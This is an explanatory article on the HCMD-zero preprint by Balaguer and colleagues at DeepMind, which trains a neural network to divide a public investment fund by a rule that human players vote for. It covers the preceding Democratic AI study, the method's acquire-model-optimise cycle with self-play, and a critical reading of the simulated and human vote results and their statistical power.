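# HCMD-zero: Jan Balaguer and colleagues' method for learning value-aligned mechanisms from human data

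## The investment game and the Democratic AI study

HCMD-zero is a method for training a neural network to share out a common fund by a rule that the people who pay into the fund will vote for. The network starts from a random rule and needs neither a definition of fair division nor an existing rule to beat. Jan Balaguer and six colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv on 21 February 2022 and revised it on 20 May. Between the two versions, they presented it as a poster at *Gamification and Multiagent Solutions*, a workshop at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Balaguer's co-author Andrea Tacchetti helped organise the workshop. It published no formal proceedings, and a 2025 review article by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, *Deep mechanism design*, still cited HCMD-zero as a preprint.

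HCMD stands for human-centred mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule that determines what each person in a shared activity receives, based on what people do. In mechanism design, economists look for rules that lead self-interested people to an outcome the designer wants. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays their own bid, every bidder has a reason to bid less than the object is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid instead, a rational bidder does best by bidding exactly what the object is worth to them.

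Results like this one depend on an assumption about how people behave, and somebody also has to decide which outcome is worth aiming for, which is hard to do on other people's behalf. Value alignment is AI researchers' term for the problem of building systems whose behaviour people prefer. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) pointed out that people hold too many different views for it to be clear whose preferences a system should follow. They therefore trained an AI system to design a rule for dividing money and scored the system by how many people voted for its rule. The seven researchers behind HCMD-zero all worked on this earlier study, to which Raphael Koster and Balaguer contributed equally, and HCMD-zero reuses its game and much of its method.

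### The Public Investment Game

Four people play ten rounds. At the start of each round every player receives an endowment of coins. One of them, the head player, always receives 10. The three tail players all receive the same amount as each other, which is 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins depending on the group, and nobody's endowment changes from one round to the next. (In groups where everyone gets 10, the head player is head in name only.) Each player then decides in private how many coins to put into a public fund, and keeps the rest. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6 and a mechanism divides it among the four. A player *i* with endowment *e*ᵢ who contributes *c*ᵢ coins finishes the round with

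*w*ᵢ × 1.6 × (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ + *c*₄) + (*e*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)

coins, where *w*ᵢ is the share of the fund that the mechanism assigns to that player. No share can be negative and the four must add up to 1, so the mechanism can neither create money nor hold any back. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), in *HCMD-zero*, paid their participants real money in proportion to these amounts, added up over the ten rounds.

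To compare two mechanisms, the researchers have a group play the game once under each. Every player then votes for the one they would like to play under again. In the HCMD-zero experiments, the majority vote decided which mechanism returned for a third paid game. Koster and colleagues chose the mechanism by lottery, giving each a chance equal to its share of the vote, so one with three votes out of four had a 75% chance of returning. In both designs, players had a reason to vote truthfully because the vote affected their later earnings. Nobody explained the mechanisms to the players, who had to work out the rules from what they saw everyone contribute and receive after each round.

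### One round under three rules

Koster and colleagues used three rules from political philosophy as baselines. The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally among the players. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution. The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their endowment each player contributed, on the principle that people should be responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with.

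In a group with endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the head player might contribute 5 coins and each tail player both of theirs. The 11 coins contributed grow to a fund of 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. The libertarian rule gives the head player 8 and each tail player 3.2. The liberal egalitarian rule uses the fractions of endowment contributed, which are 0.5, 1, 1 and 1 and sum to 3.5. The head player therefore gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund, or about 2.5 coins, and each tail player gets 1/3.5, or about 5.0.

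| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's total for the round | Head player's total after keeping all 10 coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 | 12.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 | 10.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 |

Three of the four voters are tail players, and judging by this one round, they would pick the liberal egalitarian rule. But the last column shows that the head player gains 3 coins by contributing under the libertarian rule and would do better to keep everything under either of the others. If the head player notices this and stops contributing, the fund under the liberal egalitarian rule shrinks from 17.6 coins to 9.6, and each tail player's payout falls from 5.0 to 3.2, the same as they got under the libertarian rule. A rule that gave the tail players the whole fund would pay them 5.9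 each at first, but also 3.2 once the head player stopped. The head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, so a designer who wants the tail players' votes over ten rounds has to keep the head player contributing.

Under the strict egalitarian rule, a coin in the fund becomes 1.6 coins split four ways, so the player who contributed it gets only 0.4 back. Every player, head or tail, therefore earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute.

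People behaved much as one would expect from this arithmetic. In a first experiment with 756 players, Koster and colleagues found that contributions fell over the rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players quickly learned to contribute, while the head player's contributions stayed flat, and head players gave less when the tail players were poorer. The comparison between rules is loose because the strict egalitarian figures came from the practice rounds at the start of each session and every group played the rules in the same order. The researchers report a nearly identical pattern in their second experiment, which varied the order.

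### How Democratic AI trained a mechanism

Many rules besides these three are possible, far too many to test on people one at a time. Koster and colleagues searched among them using a four-step cycle they named acquire, model, optimise and repeat.

The researchers first recorded people playing the game under a variety of mechanisms. They then used imitation learning to build virtual participants from the recordings. A neural network learned to predict and reproduce what people did, with no assumption about what they were trying to achieve. The network took in all four players' endowments, contributions and payouts, kept a memory of earlier rounds, and produced a probability for each possible contribution in the next round, from 0 to 10 coins. The virtual participants voted according to a formula the researchers had written.

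A second network then acted as the mechanism. It received the endowments and contributions of the current round and set the four shares. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its own settings to raise a score. Here the score was the number of votes the network won from virtual participants against a fixed rival, the liberal egalitarian rule. Training ran for 10,000 updates of 1,024 simulated games each, or about ten million games in total, which is why the team did not train on live players.

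Finally, the researchers tried the trained mechanism on new people and fed the new recordings back into the virtual participants. Repeating this cycle produced the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. The researchers gave the network no memory, so HCRM could not reward or punish players for actions in earlier rounds. This limited the mechanism somewhat, but it let them plot the whole policy on a flat chart, with the head player's contribution on one axis, the tail players' average contribution on the other, and colours showing who got the money.

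### What people voted for

In the main experiment, new players recruited online in the UK and the US played ten practice rounds with an equal split, ten rounds under HCRM and ten under one of the three older rules. Half the groups played under the older rule before HCRM. Koster and colleagues report that HCRM took 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% (951 of 1,744) against the liberal egalitarian rule. All three results have a p-value below 0.001, after correcting for the tendency of the four people in a game to vote alike.

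The third margin deserves the closest look, because the liberal egalitarian rule was the strongest of the older rules in the team's simulations and is the one HCMD-zero was later tested against. The margin varied with inequality. HCRM won 64.5% of the votes when all four players had equal endowments, 54.5% when the tail players had 6 or 8 coins, and 47.4% when they had 2 or 4. Koster and colleagues treat that last figure as showing no reliable difference (p = 0.897), but their test was one-tailed, so it could detect HCRM winning more than half the votes but not less than half. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the same study, lists the votes for each endowment separately. HCRM won 51.8% where the tail players had 4 coins but only 43.5% where they had 2, so most voters in the most unequal groups preferred the older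 rule.

The preprint's list also adds up to 1,768 votes in the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule, not 1,744. The larger number agrees with the journal article's total of 4,776 participants for its first three experiments, and would lower HCRM's share to 53.8%. HCRM wins narrowly with either total.

The virtual participants were good enough to train a mechanism that won overall, but their votes poorly predicted which groups would like it. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, they gave HCRM between 51.0% and 51.9% of their votes in all five endowment conditions, while real players gave it between 43.5% and 64.5%.

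To test whether models of real people were necessary, Koster and colleagues trained a second mechanism on simulated players who adjusted their contributions to maximise their own earnings. These rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual participants, so the two mechanisms differed in training only in how the simulated players contributed. Of 736 people who played under both, 57.2% preferred HCRM. When endowments were unequal, the mechanism trained on rational players paid out mostly to the tail players and little to the head player. Real head players soon stopped contributing, as in the worked round above, and the groups earned less in total than they did under HCRM. When endowments were equal, the two mechanisms were about equally popular (47.9% for HCRM). The argument for human data therefore rests on the unequal groups, and even there the preprint shows that HCRM's lead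 varied. HCRM won about two-thirds of the votes when the tail players had 6 or 8 coins, but only 51.4% when they had 4 and 55.4% when they had 2.

The last test compared HCRM with human referees. The team recruited 61 former players, trained them for about an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. Each referee divided the fund for a new group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, and the same group also played under HCRM. HCRM won 62.4% of the votes. Compared with HCRM, the referees were reluctant to give the head player a low payout, and they gave too little to tail players who contributed generously from a small endowment. The referees had practised on only three full games with virtual participants, compared with ten million for HCRM. But they could remember what each player had done in earlier rounds and, as Koster and colleagues note, they had a lifetime's experience of fair and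 unfair treatment.

Players seem to have voted mainly with money in mind. After voting, they answered seven questions about the two mechanisms, including which was fairer and which would do better for the group. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues report that players' answers about which mechanism would leave them personally better off predicted their votes far better than their answers to any other question.

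The network had mostly rediscovered the liberal egalitarian rule, since HCRM's payouts broadly follow the fraction of their endowment that players contribute. But HCRM returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of what they have. The head player in the worked round, who contributed 5 coins out of 10, is right at that threshold. If the head player had contributed 2 coins, the liberal egalitarian rule would still have paid back 0.8 of a coin, and HCRM almost nothing. Koster and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that people in such games like being able to punish free riders, the players who draw on the fund without contributing their share. HCRM also achieved a better balance than its rivals between a group's total earnings and how equally the players shared them.

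In groups with equal endowments, where there was no inequality to correct, the network instead paid generous contributors more than the libertarian rule would have, according to Tacchetti and colleagues. They suggest that this helped players who did not know the rule learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

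## How HCMD-zero learns a mechanism

To train a mechanism on virtual participants, a designer needs recordings of people playing under a similar mechanism, but the mechanism does not exist until training is over. Tacchetti and colleagues call this a "general paradox for human-centered mechanism design". HCRM, for example, pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their endowment. The liberal egalitarian rule always returns something to a player who contributes, so people playing under it never put in 3 coins out of 10 and got nothing back. A player treated that way might contribute more the next time or stop contributing altogether, and virtual participants that imitate people playing under the liberal egalitarian rule have no data to predict which. Koster and colleagues acknowledged that their virtual participants had to generalise beyond the human data in this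 way.

HCMD-zero deals with the problem by improving the mechanism a little at a time. Each iteration goes through the Acquire, Model and Optimise steps from Democratic AI, and the improved mechanism then goes to new people. Balaguer and colleagues repeat the cycle until another iteration no longer gains votes.

### Acquire: two games under one mechanism

In each iteration, groups of four people play two ten-round games and vote for the one they preferred. Both games use the same undisclosed mechanism. In the first iteration it is a random mechanism, and in later iterations it is the one the last Optimise step produced. The endowments are also the same in both games, so the games differ only in what the players do. For example, the head player might contribute 8 coins early in one game and the other players follow, while everybody holds back in the second game.

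Some games under the current mechanism turn out better than others by luck, and the votes show which. HCMD-zero can learn from these differences without anyone having to show people a better mechanism first. Training can then change the mechanism so that the kind of game people prefer happens more often.

A drawback of this design is that anything the two games share, including the mechanism, cannot affect which one wins the vote. If people like a rule because it is easy to work out, both games under that rule benefit equally, and the preference will not show up in the votes. Such preferences may well exist. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues found that a statistical model that predicted votes from payouts and contributions could not fully explain HCRM's lead over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. They concluded that something they had left out of the model also affected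 how people voted.

### Model: predicting contributions and votes

The team fits two separate models to the recordings from all iterations so far, one for contributions and one for votes.

The contribution model is a smaller version of the one in Democratic AI. Its main part is an LSTM, a type of neural network that carries information forward from one round to the next. The LSTM had 4 units in the first three iterations and 8 in the rest, compared with 16 in Democratic AI, because there are few recordings in the early iterations and a large network would memorise them.

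The first version of the HCMD-zero preprint lists this network's inputs as endowments and contributions, but not payouts, which the Democratic AI network received. The omission is probably a slip in the write-up, because virtual participants with no information about payouts could not react to the mechanism, and training would not have pushed the mechanism to keep the head player contributing.

The vote model is simpler. It describes a game by 120 numbers: the endowment, contribution and payout of each of the four players in each of the ten rounds. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a single score for the game. If the two games score *s*₁ and *s*₂, the probability that the player votes for the first is

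*e*^*s*₁ / (*e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂).

With scores of 0.4 and 0.1, this is 1.49 / (1.49 + 1.11), or 57%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so 5.4 and 5.1 would also give 57%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that best predict the recorded votes, with a penalty on large weights to keep the model from fitting noise in a small sample.

This formula is called the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that developers of language models use it to turn people's choices between pairs of answers into a score for each answer. They point out that this practice treats the people choosing as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise. HCMD-zero does the same, because it uses one set of weights for every voter. If a player who cares about the whole group and a player who cares only about their own earnings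 had the same experience, it predicts the same vote for both.

### Optimise: a contest against a copy

The mechanism is a graph network, a neural network that represents the players as connected points and applies the same calculation to each. As in Democratic AI, it has no memory, so it sets the four shares from the current round alone.

The team trains the mechanism by self-play. Virtual participants play one game under the mechanism and another under a copy of it, then vote between the two. Identical mechanisms split the votes evenly on average, but a small change to one can alter its share. The training algorithm computes which small change would gain the mechanism the most votes against the copy, and adjusts it in that direction.

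In the investment game, all four players can earn more if they all contribute more. The two mechanisms, however, compete for the players' four votes, so each vote for one is lost to the other. Game theorists call this a constant-sum game. Subtracting two votes from each mechanism's total makes it zero-sum, with an even split counting as 0 for both. The game is also symmetric, because both mechanisms have the same options.

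In games of this kind, a strategy at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by switching, beats or ties every other strategy. If it lost to some rival, the other side could gain by switching to that rival. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019), which Balaguer and colleagues cite for self-play, sets out this property. A mechanism at equilibrium would therefore take at least half of the votes, on average, against any rival, including one that nobody had thought of during training. This is why HCMD-zero can do without a known baseline. The guarantee covers only the voters in the simulation, and the equilibrium may be a lottery over several mechanisms, whereas self-play produces just one.

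Self-play also keeps the rival close in strength, because the rival is a copy that always starts level with the mechanism. Balduzzi and colleagues show that an agent soon stops learning anything from a much weaker opponent. In the vote model, a mechanism that is level with its rival gains about 2.5 percentage points of the vote by raising its score by 0.1. Once its score is 5 higher than its rival's, it already has more than 99% of the vote, and the same improvement gains it less than 0.1 points. A random mechanism would therefore be a poor permanent rival.

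To find the best direction for each adjustment, the team used much the same method as in Democratic AI, where Koster and colleagues gave the formula

*S* = *J* + *J*₀ × Σ log *p*(*c*ᵢₜ).

The algorithm changes the network's parameters to increase *S*. *J* is the expected number of votes, and *J*₀ is the same number treated as a constant. *p*(*c*ᵢₜ) is the probability the contribution model gave to player *i*'s contribution in round *t*. The sum covers all four players and rounds 2 to 10. It excludes round 1 because players choose their first contribution before the mechanism has paid anyone.

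The first term covers the direct effect of the shares on votes. Payouts change smoothly as the shares change, so calculus gives this effect exactly. Contributions come in whole coins, so the second term works with their probabilities, which do change smoothly. It shifts the payouts in ways that make the contributions seen in popular games more likely.

Each adjustment uses 1,000 simulated games, divided equally among the five endowment conditions. Balaguer and colleagues made 2,000 adjustments in every iteration except the last, which had 10,000. Making more adjustments per iteration reduces the number of iterations needed, and so the number of people to recruit and pay, but it also moves the mechanism further from anything the recorded players encountered, making the virtual participants' simulated behavior more of a guess.

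### When to stop

After each iteration, the team runs a meta-game, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes as a game in which the choices are whole strategies instead of single moves. Here the strategies are the mechanisms from every iteration so far. The team compares each pair in 100 simulated games and records the vote shares in a table. Training has converged once the newest mechanism no longer beats all the older ones, or beats them by only a negligible margin.

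The voters in this election are all virtual participants from the latest iteration. Convergence therefore means that the team can no longer find improvements with its current model of people, though it might find some with a better one.

### The differences from Democratic AI

| | Democratic AI | HCMD-zero |
|---|---|---|
| Rival during training | Liberal egalitarian rule | Copy of the mechanism |
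| Votes of virtual participants | Formula written by the researchers | Linear model fitted to recorded votes |
| Mechanisms in the recordings | A variety, including early versions of HCRM | Random at first, then the latest version |
| Contribution model | LSTM | Smaller LSTM |
| Mechanism | Graph network without memory | Graph network without memory |

Neither method assumes that people are rational or needs a designer to choose a goal. HCMD-zero also does without the known rival and the hand-written voting formula that the other method uses.

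To find the rival, Koster and colleagues defined a family of rules with two settings. One determined how far payouts depended on the fraction of their endowment that players contributed, rather than the number of coins. The other determined how far a player's payout depended on their own contribution, rather than everyone else's. The team ran a simulated round-robin election among these rules and trained HCRM against the winner, the liberal egalitarian rule. A rival could not be found this way in a setting where nobody has a good family of rules to start from.

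The voting formula came from pilot studies, in which relative payout (payout divided by endowment) best predicted votes. Koster and colleagues added up each player's relative payouts over the ten rounds of each game, took the difference between the two games, and converted it into a probability with a logistic function of slope 1.4. Under this formula, a tail player with an endowment of 2 coins a round has a 67% chance of voting for a game that paid them one coin more in total than the other game. For a head player with 10 coins a round, the chance is 53%.

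HCMD-zero's vote model learns its own weights, but it cannot reproduce this pattern. Endowments are the same in both games, so their contribution to the score cancels out when the model compares the two, and a linear model cannot divide a payout by an endowment. If the model uses plain coin amounts, as the preprint's description suggests, an extra coin has the same effect on the predicted vote whether the tail players start with 2 coins or 8. How much this matters is unclear. In Koster and colleagues' preprint, relative payout was the only quantity that helped predict votes against all four rivals, but in the comparison with the liberal egalitarian rule, the plain number of coins was a slightly stronger predictor (*t* = 5.31, against 4.15 for relative payout).

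Both HCMD-zero and Koster and colleagues' earlier method repeat their steps. The earlier procedure has a Repeat step, and Koster and colleagues state in their journal article that they went through the cycle more than once to obtain HCRM. Their preprint, which appeared a month before HCMD-zero, contains the same account and adds that the training data included games played under earlier versions of HCRM. In the first version of the HCMD-zero preprint, Balaguer and colleagues wrote that the earlier method "is not an iterative method" and that it modelled people's behaviour once and for all, but they dropped this passage from the second version. HCMD-zero adds a fixed schedule, in which every iteration collects data under the latest mechanism and a stated test determines when to stop.

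*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, gives some idea of what repetition adds. It used a different game, in which a mechanism hands out resources from a common pool and players decide how much to give back. The virtual players correctly predicted how people would behave under a hand-designed rule that was not in the training data, so imitation can sometimes extrapolate well without new recordings. The researchers then retrained the virtual players on data from 453 more groups, many of which had played under good mechanisms, and used them to train a second mechanism. Players had earned about as much under the first mechanism as under the hand-designed rule. They earned more than that under the second, though the earnings were shared less equally. But the second comparison had twice as many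 groups per mechanism, which made a small difference easier to detect, so repetition may not fully explain the better result.

### The assumptions that remain

HCMD-zero's simulator contains all the rules of the investment game, and the training algorithm uses them directly to calculate how a change in the shares would change the payouts. Balaguer and colleagues describe the method as requiring "zero human knowledge" and no knowledge of the environment dynamics (how the game unfolds in response to what the mechanism does), which is too strong for the system they built.

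The claim is easier to defend if it is about people. The researchers formally describe the dynamics as including the players' contributions and votes as well as the game's arithmetic, and HCMD-zero does learn the human part from data. Their criticism of Democratic AI on this point was also about its voting formula.

They anticipate objections to their training algorithm by saying that any reinforcement learning technique suited to the problem could replace it. This is reasonable up to a point, since many such techniques need only the outcome of each game and not the derivatives of its rules. Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) tried one of these techniques in *The Good Shepherd*, a companion paper from the same month. They made small random changes to a mechanism, let simulated players adapt to each variant, and moved the mechanism towards the variants that did best. In twelve simple two-player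 games, this worked at least as well as the best of the standard strategies they compared it with. However, those mechanisms had only five adjustable numbers, and for a one-round version of the investment game they reported results only for a method that used derivatives.

A different algorithm would still need a simulator. A program has to calculate what each virtual participant receives over millions of games, so the rules must be known or learned from data. Training on live players instead would take too much data. The researchers know the investment game's rules exactly because they wrote them. A designer working on a tax or a housing market would have to estimate how the economy responds, and HCMD-zero has no step for that.

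The linear vote model assumes that voters' preferences take a limited form. It can represent a voter who likes high payouts or resents payouts to the head player, but not one who dislikes any gap between their own payout and other people's, whichever of them is ahead. This is because a weighted sum can only rise or only fall as the gap changes. The choice is understandable, since the first iteration had only a few hundred votes and a more flexible model might have fitted noise.

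A mechanism without memory cannot follow some rules, such as excusing a first low contribution but punishing a second. The 2025 common-pool study used a mechanism with memory, so the general approach does not require this restriction.

Self-play works reliably only if a mechanism that beats its predecessor also beats everything the predecessor beat, and majority votes do not always behave this way. Suppose three people vote on how to divide 12 coins. A split of 6, 6 and 0 loses to 7, 0 and 5, because the first and third voters gain. That split loses to 0, 5 and 7, which in turn loses to 6, 6 and 0. Self-play could cycle through such options, winning every contest against its latest copy without getting any better overall. HCMD-zero's network rules out this simple example because it treats all players alike and so cannot favour particular seats, but it could still cycle between favouring different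 patterns of contribution.

Balaguer and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in a footnote. They found no voting cycles in their meta-game and suggest that if some appeared, a designer could use methods that train against a mixture of earlier opponents. Balduzzi and colleagues found that such methods greatly outperformed self-play in resource-allocation games with many cycles.

The meta-game is a weak test for cycles, though, because its virtual participants vote according to the Bradley–Terry formula. Models of this type "impose transitivity", according to *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), so a voter who scores game A above B and B above C must also score A above C. Four voters with different interests could still produce a cycle, but this is unlikely when the mechanisms are closely matched. For small gaps in score, the chance of a vote is almost exactly one half plus a quarter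 of the gap (57.5% for the gap of 0.3 above, where the full formula gives 57.4%). The vote share then depends only on the difference between the two mechanisms' average scores, and a ranking by average score cannot contain a cycle. Real voters might produce cycles that these virtual participants never would. The test also doesn't cover mechanisms outside the table, and Balduzzi and colleagues warn that a strategy that seems to lose to the others may belong to a cycle whose remaining members nobody has tried.

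## What the simulations and the human vote showed

HCMD-zero met its stopping test at the seventh iteration. By then 414 groups, or 1,656 people, had played under its successive mechanisms, at a cost of about $40,000, or roughly $24 a person. Each iteration added an average of 59 groups, and so fewer than 240 votes. Balaguer and colleagues used the recordings to study how people's behaviour changed, and used simulated elections to follow the mechanism's progress. They asked people to choose between HCMD-zero's mechanism and another rule only at the end.

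### Changes in behaviour during training

To check whether people behaved differently under each new mechanism, the researchers tested the models from each iteration on data from later iterations. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model gives a low probability to what people did. They normalised this by the loss of the model from the same iteration as the data, so losses on the fourth dataset are relative to the fourth model's loss.

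Each model did progressively worse on later datasets. Early models had normalised losses of 23.3% and 13.8% on the fourth dataset, presumably meaning that their losses were that much higher than the fourth model's. Balaguer and colleagues conclude that people's contributions and votes had changed in response to the mechanism. Because every iteration recruited new people, the change was between successive groups of participants rather than within individuals.

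The conclusion is probably right, but the loss figures are weak evidence for it. Each model was trained on all the recordings so far, so the fourth had about four times as much data as the first. The team also doubled the size of the contribution network at the fourth iteration. Either change would help a model predict any dataset, even if people had behaved the same way throughout. The fourth model's training data also included the fourth dataset, so unless the team set some of those games aside, it was tested on games it had trained on. A fairer test would train models of equal size on the same number of games, each model using games from a single iteration, and compare them on games held out from training.

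Koster and colleagues' first experiment provides better evidence that behaviour depends on the mechanism, because contributions fell under an equal split and rose under the libertarian rule. But those two rules differ more than HCMD-zero's mechanisms do from one iteration to the next. The loss figures cannot show whether this smaller change alters behaviour enough to make the virtual participants inaccurate.

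Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation models do not account for a group's jump from one stable pattern of behaviour to another, as when telephone ownership surges once enough people have a telephone. In the investment game, a slightly more generous payout might persuade the head player to contribute, and the others might then follow. The virtual participants would be unlikely to predict this, but it would appear in the next iteration's recordings.

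### Later mechanisms against earlier ones

In the simulated elections, each new mechanism improved on the earlier ones, but by less each time, until the gains stopped at the seventh iteration.

Only the newest mechanism had trained on the virtual participants who voted, which may explain some of its lead. This advantage also makes the stopping point more convincing, because the last mechanism went through five times as many adjustments as the others and still did not gain a clear lead among the voters whose support it was trained to win.

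However, these elections could easily miss an improvement of one or two percentage points. If every virtual participant casts one whole vote, 100 simulated games per pair of mechanisms give 400 votes and a standard error of at least 2.5 percentage points. Koster and colleagues estimated votes from 4,096 simulated games in their own round-robin election.

Their preprint lists both simulated and real votes for HCRM against the three older rules, and comparing them gives some idea of how far to trust simulated voters.

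| Rival to HCRM | Simulated votes for HCRM (average of five endowment conditions) | Real votes for HCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 63.7% | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 54.5% | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 51.5% | 54.5% |

The virtual participants correctly ranked the three rivals by how hard they were for HCRM to beat, but underestimated HCRM's lead over each. This is encouraging for HCMD-zero, because its training depends mostly on predicting which of two mechanisms people would prefer, not by how much. But successive versions of one mechanism are much more alike than HCRM and an equal split. The closest match in the table is the liberal egalitarian rule, and the virtual participants failed to predict that most people in the most unequal groups would prefer it to HCRM. HCMD-zero's virtual participants were also built from less data and used a different voting model, so they may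 have been better or worse judges than these.

In the abstract of their revised preprint, Balaguer and colleagues write that training made the mechanism "more and more likely to be preferred by human participants". The evidence for this steady progress comes from simulations. During training, people always compared two games under the same mechanism, and in the final experiment they voted only on the finished mechanism. A human vote between mechanisms from different iterations, such as the first, third and seventh, would test the claim directly.

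### The rule the network learned

Balaguer and colleagues plotted the mechanism's policy on the same kind of chart as HCRM's, with the head player's contribution on the vertical axis. They drew one chart for each endowment condition and iteration.

The finished mechanism looks much like the liberal egalitarian rule, which has a simple shape on such a chart. If the head player contributes a fraction *h* of their endowment and each tail player a fraction *t*, the head player's share of the fund is

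*h* / (*h* + 3*t*).

This share depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*. When the two are equal, the head player gets 25% of the fund, whether everyone contributes everything or only a tenth. When *h* is half of *t*, the head player gets 14%. Points with the same share therefore lie on a straight line from the chart's bottom left corner, and the lines for different shares fan out from there. The trained mechanism's charts show the same pattern.

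The difference is in the bottom left corner, where contributions are low and the lines converge. Balaguer and colleagues interpret this as harsh punishment for head players who contribute too little. In one endowment condition, the share paid to a head player who contributed nothing fell from about 17% to 6.1% during training. If the tail players had contributed a total of 18 coins, for a fund of 28.8, that head player's payout would have dropped from 4.9 coins to 1.8.

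That is still more than the liberal egalitarian rule would pay, which is nothing. The trained mechanism was therefore slightly more lenient than the rule it resembles towards a head player who keeps everything, and any extra harshness must fall on those who contribute a little. This leniency may be partly due to the softmax at the end of the Democratic AI network, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. It can bring a share close to zero but never exactly to zero.

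HCMD-zero learned a policy much like HCRM's without training against the liberal egalitarian rule. This may be the most persuasive result in the preprint, because it doesn't depend on a narrow margin in a vote.

The two results are not independent, though, because the projects shared a game, a type of network and seven researchers. The Democratic AI network also received each player's contribution as a precalculated fraction of their endowment. If HCMD-zero's network had this input too, its designers had supplied the main quantity that the liberal egalitarian rule uses. The network would still have had to learn to rely on that fraction more than on the number of coins.

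The charts also cannot show how the mechanism treats a tail player who free rides on the other two, because they average the three tail players. If each has 6 coins, a round in which they contribute 4, 4 and 4 appears at the same point as one in which they contribute 6, 6 and 0.

### The vote by new participants

For the final test, new participants played under the finished mechanism and under the liberal egalitarian rule. HCMD-zero's mechanism won 54.3% of the votes, with a p-value below 0.06. This means that if people had no preference, chance would produce a result at least this extreme in less than 6% of such experiments. Researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. HCRM won almost the same share against this rule, 54.5%, but in an experiment large enough to give stronger evidence of a real preference.

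People contributed similar amounts under HCMD-zero's mechanism and the liberal egalitarian rule. Both also produced about the same balance between a group's total earnings and how equally the players shared them. If people preferred HCMD-zero's mechanism, it was not because groups earned more under it.

Balaguer and colleagues do not give the number of people who voted. Their paper *The Good Shepherd* reports 236 groups for a similar experiment, but they had to remove 39% of the responses because players had dropped out, so the number of people recruited can be a poor guide to the amount of usable data.

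A lead of 4.3 points with a p-value of about 0.06 implies a standard error of roughly 2.8 points if the test was one-tailed, which would give a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 60%. If the test was two-tailed, the standard error would be roughly 2.3 points and the interval about 50% to 59%. A tie or a comfortable win is possible, but a clear defeat is unlikely. Even a tie with the strongest of the older rules would be a good result for a mechanism that began as a random rule.

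### How large the experiment needed to be

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the preprint. Suppose that 54.3% of people really do prefer HCMD-zero's mechanism, and that a researcher wants an 80% chance of detecting this with a one-tailed test at the 5% level. NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, an online tool from an Indian institute for veterinary epidemiology, uses the standard formula for the number of votes:

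*n* = [(*z*₁ × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + *z*₂ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

Here *p*₀ is 0.5, the share expected if people have no preference, and *p*₁ is 0.543. *z*₁ = 1.645 and *z*₂ = 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5% level and the 80% chance. The top of the fraction is 0.822 + 0.419 = 1.241. Dividing by 0.043 gives about 28.9, and squaring that gives about 830 votes. A two-tailed test, which could also detect a preference for the older rule, would need about 1,060. NIVEDI notes that researchers must choose a one-tailed test in advance.

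These figures are too low for the investment game because the formula assumes that every vote is independent, an assumption stated in *power oneproportion*, a manual page for the statistics program Stata. The four players in a group have just played the same two games. If one game went badly for everyone, all four are likely to vote against it, so their votes carry less information than four votes from separate groups.

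The usual correction in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* is to multiply the sample size by 1 + *ρ*(*m* − 1), where *m* is the group size and *ρ* measures how alike responses are within a group, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' responses) to 1 (identical). In practice, most values of *ρ* lie between 0 and 0.20. With groups of four and a *ρ* of 0.20, 1.6 times as many votes are needed.

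| Similarity of votes within a group (*ρ*) | Votes needed, one-tailed test | Votes needed, two-tailed test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 830 | 1,060 |
| 0.1 | 1,080 | 1,380 |
| 0.2 | 1,330 | 1,690 |

Votes in this game seem to cluster by group. A two-tailed test that ignored the groups would give a p-value of about 0.0002 for HCRM's 951 votes out of 1,744. In their preprint, Koster and colleagues used a test that allowed for the groups and reported only that the p-value was below 0.002.

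The standard errors estimated above correspond to about 330 independent votes if Balaguer and colleagues used a one-tailed test, or 480 if they used a two-tailed one. Both figures are less than half the number of independent votes required in the table. If the true share were 54.3%, an experiment of that size would fail to reach the 5% level about half the time, so the failure here is only weak evidence against the mechanism. An experiment that small also could not have established the preference with much confidence. For the same comparison with HCRM, Koster and colleagues recruited a larger cohort than for the other two rules because their simulations had predicted a close result.

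### One rival and one training run

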